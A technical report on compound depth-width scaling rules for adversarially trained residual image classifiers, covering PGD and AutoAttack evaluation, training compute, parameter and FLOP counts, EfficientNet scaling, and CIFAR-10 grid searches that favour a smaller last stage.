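# Compound scaling rules for adversarially robust residual networks

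## Adversarial training, wide residual networks and how their size is counted

A compound scaling rule sets how a neural network's depth and width grow together as the computing budget grows. Depth is roughly the number of layers in the network, and width is the number of values each layer computes at every position of the image. In 2019, the EfficientNet family of image classifiers made such rules standard for networks that only had to label ordinary images correctly. Some networks must also withstand adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that an attacker computes to make the classifier fail. The depth and width that give the best accuracy on ordinary images may not give the best robustness to these attacks. Two proposals from 2023 address this problem for residual networks, the type of classifier that most of this research uses. They are RobustScaling, from *Revisiting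 Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Shihua Huang et al., 2023), and the width-depth ratio. Judging either proposal requires knowing how researchers train and attack these networks and how they measure a network's size.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters so that a loss, a number measuring how wrong the outputs are, becomes small on the training images. Adversarial training does the same on images that an attack has first altered to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

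$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an image drawn from the data, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. The condition on δ limits the change in each pixel value to ε. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization.

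The usual limit ε is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten and a hundred classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the limit is usually 4/255. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted both values for their public leaderboard of robust classifiers, reasoning that changes this small should not change the true label.

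Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The attack computes how the loss responds to each pixel value and moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original. A common training setting on CIFAR is ten steps of 2/255 from a random starting point. Eight such steps can cross the whole permitted range, so the attack can reach any corner of it. The trainer then updates the parameters on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary one.

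Mądry and colleagues examined two ways this shortcut could fail. First, PGD might stop at poor local maxima. They restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests that gradient methods rarely miss a much higher loss. Second, the update might not reduce the true min-max loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees a reduction for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in practice.

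"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" found that very small networks trained against PGD predicted one class for every image, even where ordinary training of the same network produced an accurate classifier. The paper's explanation is that a boundary that must keep clear of a whole box around each image is more complicated than one that only has to separate the images themselves. Its CIFAR-10 experiments therefore used a residual network widened tenfold, which classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

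Later work often replaces the plain loss with TRADES, which adds to the clean-image loss a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. The penalty's weight controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and stability; Shihua Huang et al. (2023) use 6 by default.

### How the test attacks differ

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. Any attack may miss some harmful perturbations, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack lowers it. Papers on scaling rules often use three tests.

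PGD-20 is the training attack run for 20 steps, normally on the cross-entropy loss −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j), where z is the vector of the network's raw class scores and y is the correct class. CW-40 takes 40 steps on the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. This loss is positive exactly when the network errs, so it is tied more directly to the network's decision than cross-entropy is.

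Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how such tests can overestimate a network's robustness. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided all class scores of one published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, and its measured robustness dropped. PGD's fixed step size is a second weakness. The loss plateaus after a few iterations, so a high step count is poor evidence of a strong attack.

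Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a PGD variant that halves its own step size when progress stalls, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same variant on a loss that divides the Carlini-Wagner margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which seeks the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
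- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and simply queries the network up to 5,000 times per image.

AutoAttack runs each of its attacks only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but two of the more than 50 published models tested, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them.

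For well-behaved adversarially trained networks, the gap is smaller but still matters. Shihua Huang et al. (2023) report that one standard network at 8/255 has an accuracy of 55.9% under PGD-20, 53.2% under CW-40 and 51.7% under AutoAttack. The weaker tests can also understate differences between networks. In the same comparison, the designs AdvRush and RACL score 53.3% and 53.2% under CW-40, but 52.9% and 51.4% under AutoAttack. A lead of a point or less under PGD-20 or CW-40 is therefore weak evidence that one shape is better than another. Researchers still use those tests because they need much less computation, which matters when a study compares hundreds of networks.

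### What ten attack steps cost

An ordinary training update needs one forward pass, which computes the outputs, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the update takes about as much as three forward passes. Ten-step PGD training adds ten attack steps before each update, each with its own forward and backward pass. *SORA* (2026) counts 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch for this method.

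These extra passes take somewhat less compute than the regular ones, because the attack needs gradients for the image and not for the parameters. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts the compute for ten-step TRADES training in units of one forward pass. The attack steps take 20 units, and the clean outputs they refer to take one. The TRADES loss needs two more forward passes and a backward pass that takes four units because it covers both versions of the image. The total is 27 units, nine times the three units of an ordinary update. By the same count, ten-step training with the plain loss takes 23 units, a little under eight times an ordinary update (calculated here).

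Adversarial training with a single attack step takes less computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used one step from a random start and reached 46.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255 after 12 minutes of training. Seven-step training with the same engineering shortcuts took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%. The single-step method is also sensitive to step size. When they increased the step from 10/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy fell to zero, a failure they called catastrophic overfitting. Newer single-step methods have closed most of the gap with multi-step training. In a controlled comparison on a small residual network, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, found that one such method, LIET, was within half a point of the better of two multi-step PGD baselines under AutoAttack. LIET used 2,605 seconds of GPU time, compared with 7,027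 for that baseline.

Multi-step training nevertheless remains the reference method. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses ten-step attacks at 8/255 for its baselines, and the main CIFAR studies of network shape train the same way. The multiplier applies to all the computation in a forward pass, so any computation added to the architecture is multiplied eight- or ninefold in training. Shihua Huang et al. (2023) trained more than 1,200 networks for their study. Few researchers have the compute to train larger networks this way, so the useful question is which shape gives the most robustness for a fixed budget.

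### Residual blocks and the three stages

These networks consist mainly of convolutions. A 3 by 3 convolution slides a small filter over a grid of values, called a feature map, and at each step computes one output value from the nine positions the filter covers. Each filter produces one output grid, called a channel, so a layer has as many output channels as filters.

Stacking many such layers used to increase a network's error. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one, even on the training images. Its solution was the residual block, which computes y = F(x) + x. A shortcut carries the input x past the convolutions in F unchanged, so they only have to learn a correction to x. If no correction is useful, training can push F towards zero.

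Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) argued in *Wide Residual Networks* that the field had gone too far towards thin, very deep networks. Their wide residual network (WRN) for CIFAR starts with a stem, a single convolution with 16 channels. Three stages of residual blocks follow, with spatial resolutions of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8, and with 16k, 32k and 64k channels, where k is the widening factor. Each block has two 3 by 3 convolutions. The network ends with average pooling and a classification layer. The tenfold-widened network of Mądry and colleagues has the same channel counts as a WRN with k = 10. ImageNet networks usually have four stages and larger feature maps.

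In the name WRN-d-k, d is the number of convolutional layers and k is the widening factor. A network with N blocks in each of its three stages has d = 6N + 4. Each of the 3N blocks has two convolutions, and the remaining four are the stem and the three 1 by 1 convolutions on the shortcuts where the number of channels changes. WRN-28-10 therefore has four blocks per stage, and WRN-34-10 has five.

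In the original experiments on clean images, WRN-28-10 and WRN-40-8 had almost the same number of parameters (36.5 and 35.7 million), but the shallower and wider WRN-28-10 made fewer errors on CIFAR-10 (4.17% against 4.66%). All stages in those networks shared one N and one k, whereas in the robustness literature both can vary between stages. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Hanxun Huang et al., 2021) describes each network by three depths, D1-D2-D3, and three widening factors, W1-W2-W3. Depth here means the number of blocks in a stage, not the number of layers, so WRN-28-10 has depths 4-4-4 and widening factors 10-10-10. The three stages of each network have 16·W1, 32·W2 and 64·W3 channels.

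### Parameters and FLOPs

Network size is commonly measured by parameter count, the number of values that training adjusts, or by FLOPs, the amount of arithmetic in one forward pass. These papers count FLOPs in multiply-adds (one multiplication together with one addition). *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (He and Sun, 2014) gives a convolution's FLOPs as the product of its input channels, its output channels, the filter area and the number of positions in the output map. The product of the first three is the convolution's parameter count, so only the FLOPs depend on the size of the output map.

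A basic block with c input and c output channels has two 3 by 3 convolutions with 9c² weights each, so it has about 18c² parameters. On an H by H feature map, the block applies every weight once at each of the H² positions, which takes about 18c²H² multiply-adds.

From one WRN stage to the next, c doubles and H halves. The parameters of a block rise from 18c² to 18(2c)² = 72c², a factor of four, while its multiply-adds stay the same, since 18(2c)²(H/2)² = 18c²H². He et al. doubled the filters whenever the feature map size halved to keep the time per layer constant. If all stages have the same widening factor, a block therefore uses the same number of multiply-adds in every stage, but a stage-3 block has sixteen times the parameters of a stage-1 block.

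The following table shows the size of WRN-28-10, calculated stage by stage from the published layer sizes. The stage totals account for the first block of each stage, which has fewer input channels than output channels and a small convolution on its shortcut.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels c | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Map size H × H | 32 × 32 | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Parameters of a full block (18c²) | 0.46M | 1.84M | 7.37M |
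| Multiply-adds of a full block (18c²H²) | 0.47G | 0.47G | 0.47G |
| Parameters of the stage (four blocks) | 1.64M | 6.96M | 27.85M |
| Share of parameters | 4% | 19% | 76% |
| Multiply-adds of the stage | 1.68G | 1.78G | 1.78G |
| Share of multiply-adds | 32% | 34% | 34% |

The stages add up to 36.5 million parameters and 5.24 billion multiply-adds. Shihua Huang et al. (2023) report 36.5 million and 5.20 billion, so the calculation omits nothing significant. Stage 3 accounts for about three quarters of the parameters and about a third of the multiply-adds. Ten-step TRADES training, at 27 forward passes per image, takes 140 billion multiply-adds per image, or about 7 × 10¹⁷ for 100 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

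When all stages grow together, it hardly matters whether size is measured in parameters or multiply-adds. WRN-70-16, the largest of the standard networks in that study, has 267 million parameters and 38.8 billion multiply-adds, 7.3 and 7.5 times the figures for WRN-28-10. The choice matters more when the stages change by different amounts. By the block formulas, moving two blocks of WRN-28-10 from stage 3 to stage 1, which gives depths 6-4-2, leaves the multiply-adds unchanged but cuts the parameters from 36.5 to about 22.6 million. Replacing one stage-3 block in the original network with sixteen stage-1 blocks keeps the parameters fixed but raises the multiply-adds from 5.2 to about 12.3 billion. A thinner last stage, which Hanxun Huang et al. (2021) recommend, likewise saves a much larger share of a network's parameters than of its FLOPs.

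Neither figure measures running time. He and Sun warned that actual speed depends on hardware and implementation, and Zagoruyko and Komodakis noted that graphics processors handle a few wide layers more efficiently than many narrow ones. Their WRN-40-4 trained eight times faster than a thin residual network of 1,001 layers with a similar number of parameters. A rule that favours deep, narrow networks may therefore select networks that run more slowly than wider ones with the same FLOPs.

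Whether two networks are the same size thus depends on whether one counts parameters or FLOPs. Among the networks that Shihua Huang et al. (2023) list, WRN-34-12 has 66.5 million parameters and WRN-34-R, a network from Hanxun Huang et al. (2021) with a reduced last stage, has 68.1 million. But WRN-34-R needs 19.1 billion multiply-adds, while WRN-34-12 needs only 9.6 billion. WRN-34-R is closer in FLOPs to WRN-46-14, which needs 18.6 billion multiply-adds but has 128 million parameters, almost twice as many as WRN-34-R.

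## The EfficientNet rule for clean accuracy, and EfficientNets trained adversarially

Before 2019, researchers who wanted a more accurate image classifier usually enlarged one dimension of an existing network. Some added layers (He et al.), some added channels (Zagoruyko and Komodakis), and some used larger images. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) asked whether increasing all three together, in fixed proportions, would give more accuracy for the same computation. Their rule is the point of comparison for later scaling rules for robust networks.

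### How the rule works

The rule starts from a small baseline network and keeps its layer types. It changes three multipliers: d for the number of layers in every stage, w for the number of channels in every layer, and r for the height and width of the input image. The user picks one number, φ, to match the available budget, and φ sets all three:

$$d=\alpha^{\phi},\qquad w=\beta^{\phi},\qquad r=\gamma^{\phi},\qquad \alpha\,\beta^{2}\,\gamma^{2}\approx 2,\qquad \alpha,\beta,\gamma\ge 1$$

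The constraint follows from how the convolutions' FLOPs depend on these multipliers. Doubling the depth doubles the number of convolutions and so the FLOPs. Doubling the width doubles both the input and output channels of a convolution, which quadruples its FLOPs. Doubling the resolution doubles both sides of every feature map, which also quadruples the FLOPs. The total therefore grows as d·w²·r², or (αβ²γ²)^φ. With αβ²γ² near 2, raising φ by one roughly doubles the FLOPs.

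Tan and Le first set φ to 1, which assumes about twice the baseline's budget, and ran a small grid search over α, β and γ that met the constraint. For their baseline, EfficientNet-B0, the best values were 1.2 for depth, 1.1 for width and 1.15 for resolution. They then froze these constants and raised φ to produce larger networks, named B1 to B7. B0 came from a neural architecture search, an automated search over layer designs, which rewarded accuracy and penalised FLOPs relative to a target of 400 million.

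The product of the three constants is actually 1.92, so φ = 7 multiplies the FLOPs by about 96 (calculated here). This is close to the measured increase for the largest network, B7, which uses 37 billion multiply-adds, 95 times B0's 0.39 billion. B7 has only about 12 times as many parameters as B0, 66 million against 5.3 million, because larger images add computation but no parameters. Accuracy on ImageNet rises from 77.1% for B0 to 84.3% for B7, which equalled the best earlier result, from a network with 557 million parameters.

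Tan and Le acknowledged that searching for the constants directly around a large network might give better ones, but they judged that this would take too much compute. The rule therefore assumes that the best proportions for one doubling of a small network also hold for the next six doublings.

### What happens when only one dimension grows

To argue for balanced scaling, Tan and Le began by enlarging B0 along one dimension at a time. Accuracy rose at first in each case, but the gains shrank quickly after about 80%. They attribute this to the dimensions depending on each other. A larger image needs more layers, so that each output value still covers the same part of the scene, and more channels to represent the finer detail.

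They also compared the ways of scaling at roughly equal compute. The table gives clean ImageNet accuracies for B0 enlarged to about 1.8 billion multiply-adds and for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer residual network, enlarged to about 16 billion.

| Scaling | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 76.0% |
| Depth × 4 | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| Width × 2 | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| Resolution × 2 | 79.1% | 77.5% |
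| All three together | 81.1% | 78.8% |

Scaling depth, width and resolution together beats scaling the best single dimension by 2.0 points on B0 but by only 0.7 on ResNet-50. The ResNet comparison is also slightly uneven, because the compound version uses 16.7 billion multiply-adds and the widened one uses 14.7 billion. So on the type of network that most robustness research uses, compound scaling improved even clean accuracy only modestly over scaling depth alone.

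### Later rules for clean accuracy

Dollár, Singh and Girshick (2021), in *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling*, showed that the exact constants matter little. If each dimension contributes equally to a doubling of FLOPs, depth grows by the cube root of 2, about 1.26, while width and resolution each grow by the sixth root, about 1.12. These values are close to Tan and Le's, and networks scaled with them were about as accurate, without a search for the constants. They then varied the share of the extra computation that goes to width. On EfficientNet-B0, every share they tested below 100% gave similar accuracy at equal FLOPs, while scaling width alone was clearly worse.

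The running times differed much more. Time on graphics processors correlated more closely with the number of values the convolutions output (0.99 or higher) than with FLOPs (0.81), and widening adds the fewest such values. Dollár and colleagues therefore recommended "fast scaling", which puts 80% of the growth into width. B0 enlarged this way to 4.1 billion multiply-adds had an error of 17.7%, compared with 17.4% for EfficientNet-B4 at 4.4 billion. It took 11.1 minutes per training epoch, compared with 19.2 for B4, but had 36.1 million parameters, compared with B4's 19.3 million.

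Another of their experiments bears on how to divide blocks among stages. They compared two RegNetY networks, one scaled up from a small network and one found by random search directly at 4 billion multiply-adds. The searched network had lower error (17.7% against 18.3%) and far fewer parameters (22.4 million against 36.2 million). They noted that searched networks at this size have fewer blocks in the last stage, and a rule that multiplies every stage by the same factor cannot produce this shape.

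In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) found that the best dimension to enlarge depends on how long the network trains. They trained residual networks of 26 to 400 layers at several widths and image sizes. With 10 epochs of training, widening gave the best accuracy for a given running time. With 100 epochs, the best choice varied with image size, and with 350, deepening was best by a large margin at every image size. They suspect that wider networks overfit in longer training, because widening adds more parameters than deepening does. They advised against deriving scaling rules only from small networks, short training runs or a single baseline, and criticized earlier work, including Tan and Le's, on these grounds. The advice is harder to follow in adversarial training, where each run takes eight or nine times as much computation.

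Bello and colleagues also thought that EfficientNet's scaling rule increases image size too fast. B7 uses images of 600 by 600 pixels, but in their experiments larger images brought diminishing returns above 320 by 320. Shrinking the images of existing EfficientNets, with depth and width unchanged, gave better accuracy for a given running time. For vision transformers, however, *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that changing the resolution works better than changing the model when computation is tight. Changes to the layers can also matter more than the scaling rule. With identical training, a network from *EfficientNetV2* (2021) outperformed B7 with 37% fewer FLOPs and trained 4.1 times faster, an improvement that the paper attributes to the architecture.

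Work from 2026 has returned to depth against width, mostly in language models, and has not settled the matter:

- Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained 152 shapes of up to 50 million parameters and found that the preferred depth grows faster than the preferred width.
- Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 transformers of up to about 7 billion parameters and concluded that width should grow almost three times as fast as depth, measured by the exponents. They used a single random seed, and they give the deeper of their two largest networks 6.38 billion parameters in one place and 7.08 billion in another.
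- Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted about 200 published results and found that one part of the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth and another in inverse proportion to width. For a fixed number of parameters, that would make equal growth of the two the best choice (calculated here).

*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) supports the general idea of joint scaling for residual networks. In its experiments, the best depth depended on the width, and extra layers sometimes raised the test loss in narrow networks.

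### Scaling ResNets under adversarial training

These results all concern clean accuracy. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie et al., 2020), co-written by Tan and Le, was the first systematic test of compound scaling under adversarial training. Its main subject is the activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies between convolutions. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Adversarial training uses gradients both to construct the attack and to update the parameters, and Xie and colleagues argued that this jump makes both gradients worse. Replacing ReLU with the smooth function SiLU, which multiplies x by a sigmoid of x, raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 from 33.0% to 42.3% and its clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%.

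Xie and colleagues increased the depth, width and image size of ResNet-50, first separately and then together. They used SiLU in these experiments and repeated some of them with ReLU. They trained each ResNet on ImageNet for 100 epochs against a single-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and measured robust accuracy with PGD-200, a 200-step attack with the same limit. The FLOPs in the table are estimates relative to ResNet-50, calculated for this report from published FLOP counts and layer sizes.

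| Network | FLOPs | Clean, SiLU | PGD-200, SiLU | PGD-200, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 224 pixels | 1 | 69.7% | 42.3% | 33.0% |
| ResNet-101 (2× deeper) | 1.9 | 72.9% | 45.5% | – |
| ResNet-152 (3× deeper) | 2.7 | 73.9% | 46.0% | 39.4% |
| ResNeXt-50-32x4d ("2× wider") | 1.0 | 71.2% | 42.5% | – |
| ResNeXt-50-32x8d ("4× wider") | 2.1 | 73.6% | 45.1% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-50, 299 pixels | 1.8 | 70.9% | 43.8% | – |
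| ResNet-50, 380 pixels | 2.9 | 71.6% | 44.1% | 36.9% |
| ResNeXt-152-32x8d, 380 pixels | 16 | 78.2% | 51.2% | 46.3% |

Every enlargement raised both clean and robust accuracy. The gain from larger images was the least expected, because many researchers believed that giving the attacker more pixels to alter would make a network less robust. Xie and colleagues conjectured that larger images may allow stronger attacks during training, which would improve robustness but lower clean accuracy somewhat, and may also increase the network's capacity. They did not test the two effects separately.

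The network labeled "2× wider" is a ResNeXt, a residual network that splits its 3 by 3 convolutions into groups. Each group processes only its own channels, so extra channels add little computation. Dollár and colleagues count 4.2 billion multiply-adds for ResNeXt-50 and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50. The "2× wider" network therefore uses about as many FLOPs as the baseline, and its gain of 0.2 points in robust accuracy is weak evidence about the value of width.

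Comparisons are fairer between networks that use similar amounts of computation. At about twice the baseline's FLOPs, the deeper ResNet-101 gains 3.2 points and the wider ResNeXt-50-32x8d gains 2.8, too small a difference to rank the two. At nearly three times the FLOPs, ResNet-152 gains 3.7 points, while using larger images adds only 1.8. With ReLU, these gains are 6.4 and 3.9 points. Higher resolution thus improves robustness, but less than greater depth does for the same computation.

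Xie and colleagues concluded that compound scaling is more effective than scaling one dimension. Their largest network is 5.2 points more robust than ResNet-152 but uses about six times the FLOPs. With SiLU, its total gain of 8.9 points is close to the 8.3-point sum of the separate gains from ResNet-152, the wider ResNeXt and the 380-pixel images. With ReLU, the total is 13.3 and the sum is 14.0. Per doubling of FLOPs, the combined network gains about 2.2 points with SiLU, less than ResNet-152 at 2.6 (calculated here). Returns may well diminish at larger sizes, and a residual network scaled to 16 times the FLOPs by depth alone might do worse than the combined network. Xie and colleagues did not train one, so their study has no equivalent of Tan and Le's comparison at equal FLOPs.

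The activation function also mattered more than most of the changes in shape. ResNet-152 with ReLU reached 39.4%, less than the much smaller ResNet-50 with SiLU. Comparing two scaling rules is therefore of little use unless both sets of networks use the same activation.

### EfficientNet-B0 to B7 and L1

Xie and colleagues then trained the EfficientNets themselves with the same settings. From B0 to B7, clean accuracy rose from 65.1% to 79.8%, and robust accuracy under PGD-200 at 4/255 rose from 37.6% to 57.0%. EfficientNet-L1, a larger network outside Tan and Le's original series, reached 80.5% clean accuracy and 58.0% robust accuracy.

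For their best result, they trained L1 for 200 epochs instead of 100, lowered the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and added dropout, stochastic depth and automatic data augmentation, which all limit overfitting. They also stopped training early and averaged the network's parameters during training. L1 then reached 82.2% clean accuracy and 58.6% under PGD-200. The best earlier result they cite was 72.7% and 47.0%, from a ResNet-152 with a different smooth activation. The extra training methods added only 0.6 points to L1's robustness, so most of it comes from the network and its activation.

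Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy less in larger networks. ResNet-50 fell 7.1 points, from 76.8% with ordinary training to 69.7%, while EfficientNet-L1 fell 1.9 points, from 84.1% to 82.2%.

These results are good evidence that scaling a network for clean accuracy also makes it more robust under adversarial training. B7 was 5.8 points more robust than the largest ResNeXt, with little more than half its FLOPs. But the two differ in their blocks, in the search that produced the baseline and in their proportions, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the scaling rule. Xie and colleagues called their own ResNet scaling hand-designed and possibly suboptimal, and for EfficientNet they used only the constants 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15, which Tan and Le had chosen for clean accuracy under ordinary training. Whether dividing B7's budget differently would give a more robust network remained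 open. The search that later produced RobustScaling addressed this question for residual networks.

It is also uncertain whether the attack was strong enough. For ResNet-50 with SiLU, accuracy fell from 48.7% under 5 steps of PGD to 43.7% under 10, 42.7% under 50 and 42.3% under 200. More steps would evidently change little, but Croce and Hein had shown that a PGD attack can level off without finding the perturbations that other attacks find. Xie and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for any of the scaled ImageNet networks. They used it only in a small check on CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer ResNet and a perturbation limit of 8/255. In that check, some smooth activations improved on ReLU by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but SiLU, which was used for all the scaling results, did significantly worse than ReLU. A stronger attack would probably not reverse the upward trend from B0 to B7, because the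 trend is large. The exact percentages are less certain, as is the assumption that the same design choices carry over to CIFAR.

### EfficientNets that never trained adversarially

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) also measured the robustness of B0 to B7 in *On Adversarial Robustness*, to find out how much robustness architecture provides by itself. They attacked networks that had only ordinary training, using ten steps of PGD at 8/255, twice the limit in Xie and colleagues' experiments. They counted an ImageNet prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's five highest scores.

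Robust accuracy by this measure rose unevenly from 8.1% for B0 to 17.0% for B4, then dropped to 9.4% for B5 and was 11.7% for B6 and 11.2% for B7. Devaguptapu and colleagues concluded that adding parameters stops helping at around 20 to 25 million. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the EfficientNet rule harms robustness at larger sizes, the opposite of what Xie and colleagues found.

The test probably explains more of the decline than the rule does. Devaguptapu and colleagues fixed all images at 224 by 224 pixels, which removes resolution, one of the three dimensions the rule scales, and affects the largest networks most. B7's clean top-five accuracy was 91.6% in their test, compared with 97.0% in Tan and Le's, so it was already performing poorly before any attack. The ranking also changes with the attack. Under AutoPGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step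 size, B7 ranked second, behind B4. All eight networks scored between 25% and 30% under AutoPGD, higher than under plain PGD, although AutoPGD is normally the stronger attack.

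## Grid searches over the depth and width of each stage

Xie and colleagues enlarged whole networks without adjusting the balance between stages. Two later studies varied the depth or width of each stage separately, training hundreds of CIFAR-10 networks that were otherwise identical. Both found that adversarially trained networks are more robust when the last stage is smaller than in a standard WRN.

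### The 2021 depth grid

Hanxun Huang et al. (2021) started from WRN-34-10, with depths 5-5-5 and widening factors 10-10-10. They let each stage have 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations at the same width. They trained with ten-step PGD at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and plain cross-entropy loss, then tested robustness with PGD-20 at the same limit. The table lists the five most robust settings and the standard one, with multiply-adds calculated from the layer sizes.

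| Depths | Parameters | Multiply-adds | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-7-1 | 22.2M | 7.60G | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| 9-9-1 | 25.9M | 8.55G | 86.90% | 53.65% |
| 7-9-3 | 39.7M | 8.55G | 86.91% | 53.16% |
| 7-7-1 | 21.3M | 6.66G | 87.01% | 52.97% |
| 7-5-1 | 17.6M | 5.72G | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| 5-5-5 (standard) | 46.2M | 6.66G | 87.06% | 51.43% |

The standard network ranked 45th. All of the top five have only one or three blocks in the last stage, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time (calculated here). All 20 networks that the paper labels as scoring 50% or less have a single block in stage 1 or stage 2.

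Changing one stage at a time led to the same conclusion. With the other two stages fixed at five blocks, removing blocks from stage 1 or stage 2 lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from stage 3 raised it. Hanxun Huang et al. conjecture that the early layers need the capacity to learn the perturbed images.

They also concluded that more parameters do not necessarily make a network more robust. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than others with more than 80 million, and the robustness of networks with about 20 million varied by about six points. But most of a WRN's parameters are in stage 3, so the most robust networks need more computation than their parameter counts suggest. The 9-7-1 network has half the parameters of the standard one but needs 14% more multiply-adds. The 7-7-1 network is a fairer comparison because it has 15 blocks, like the standard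 network, and therefore the same FLOPs. It is 1.5 points more robust than the standard network, so a little over half of the 2.6-point gain remains when computation is equal.

In *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024), the most robust design had about as many parameters as its rivals but used considerably more FLOPs. According to the paper, this suggests that both parameter count and FLOPs affect robustness, which explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models help.

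### Thinning the last stage

For width, Hanxun Huang et al. (2021) did not run a full grid. They kept five blocks per stage and changed the widening factor of one stage at a time, from 10 down to 2. Thinning stage 1 or stage 2 reduced robustness until the factor reached 4, after which it changed little. Thinning stage 3 increased it:

| Widening factors | Parameters | Multiply-adds | Clean | PGD-20 |
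|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10 | 46.2M | 6.66G | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| 10-10-8 | 33.8M | 5.87G | 87.17% | 52.62% |
| 10-10-6 | 24.1M | 5.25G | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.1M | 4.80G | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| 10-10-2 | 12.7M | 4.52G | 86.79% | 53.95% |

The 10-10-4 network is about as robust as 9-7-1. It has fewer parameters than the standard network and needs 28% fewer multiply-adds. Stage 3, the last stage, has 256 channels instead of 640, which is fewer than the 320 in stage 2. It accounts for 8% of the network's multiply-adds, compared with 34% in the standard network.

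The same network, with depths 5-5-5 and widths 10-10-10, scores 51.43% in the first table and 52.04% in the second. The 10-10-4 network scores 54.28% here and 54.99% in a later table of the same paper. Differences of about half a point between individual settings therefore mean little. The best score is probably somewhat too high, since picking the highest of 125 noisy results favours lucky runs. The steady rise from 10-10-10 to 10-10-4 is better evidence than any single score.

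### The attempt to combine depth and width

If making the last stage shallower and making it narrower each help, doing both might help more. Hanxun Huang et al. (2021) first tested how much they could reduce the stage. Removing stage 3 lowered robust accuracy to about two points below that of the standard WRN-34-10. Using one block in stage 3, with a widening factor of 2, brought it back to about 52%, level with the standard network, with only about 11.5 million parameters (calculated here).

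They then combined each of the five best depth settings with each of the five widths in the table above. None of the 25 combinations was more robust than 10-10-4 with the ordinary five blocks per stage. The combined networks also reached about 54% but needed more computation. Five of the 25 appear to be networks from the depth grid, because the list of widths includes 10-10-10.

Hanxun Huang et al. give the extra computation as a reason to drop the combinations of depth and width settings, but they seem to overstate it. They write that a network with depths 7-9-3 and widths 10-10-4 needs twice the FLOPs of WRN-34-10. By the block formulas, it needs 7.5 billion multiply-adds, about 1.1 times as many as WRN-34-10 and 1.6 times as many as a network with only the widths changed to 10-10-4. The largest of the 25 combinations needs only 1.3 times as many as WRN-34-10.

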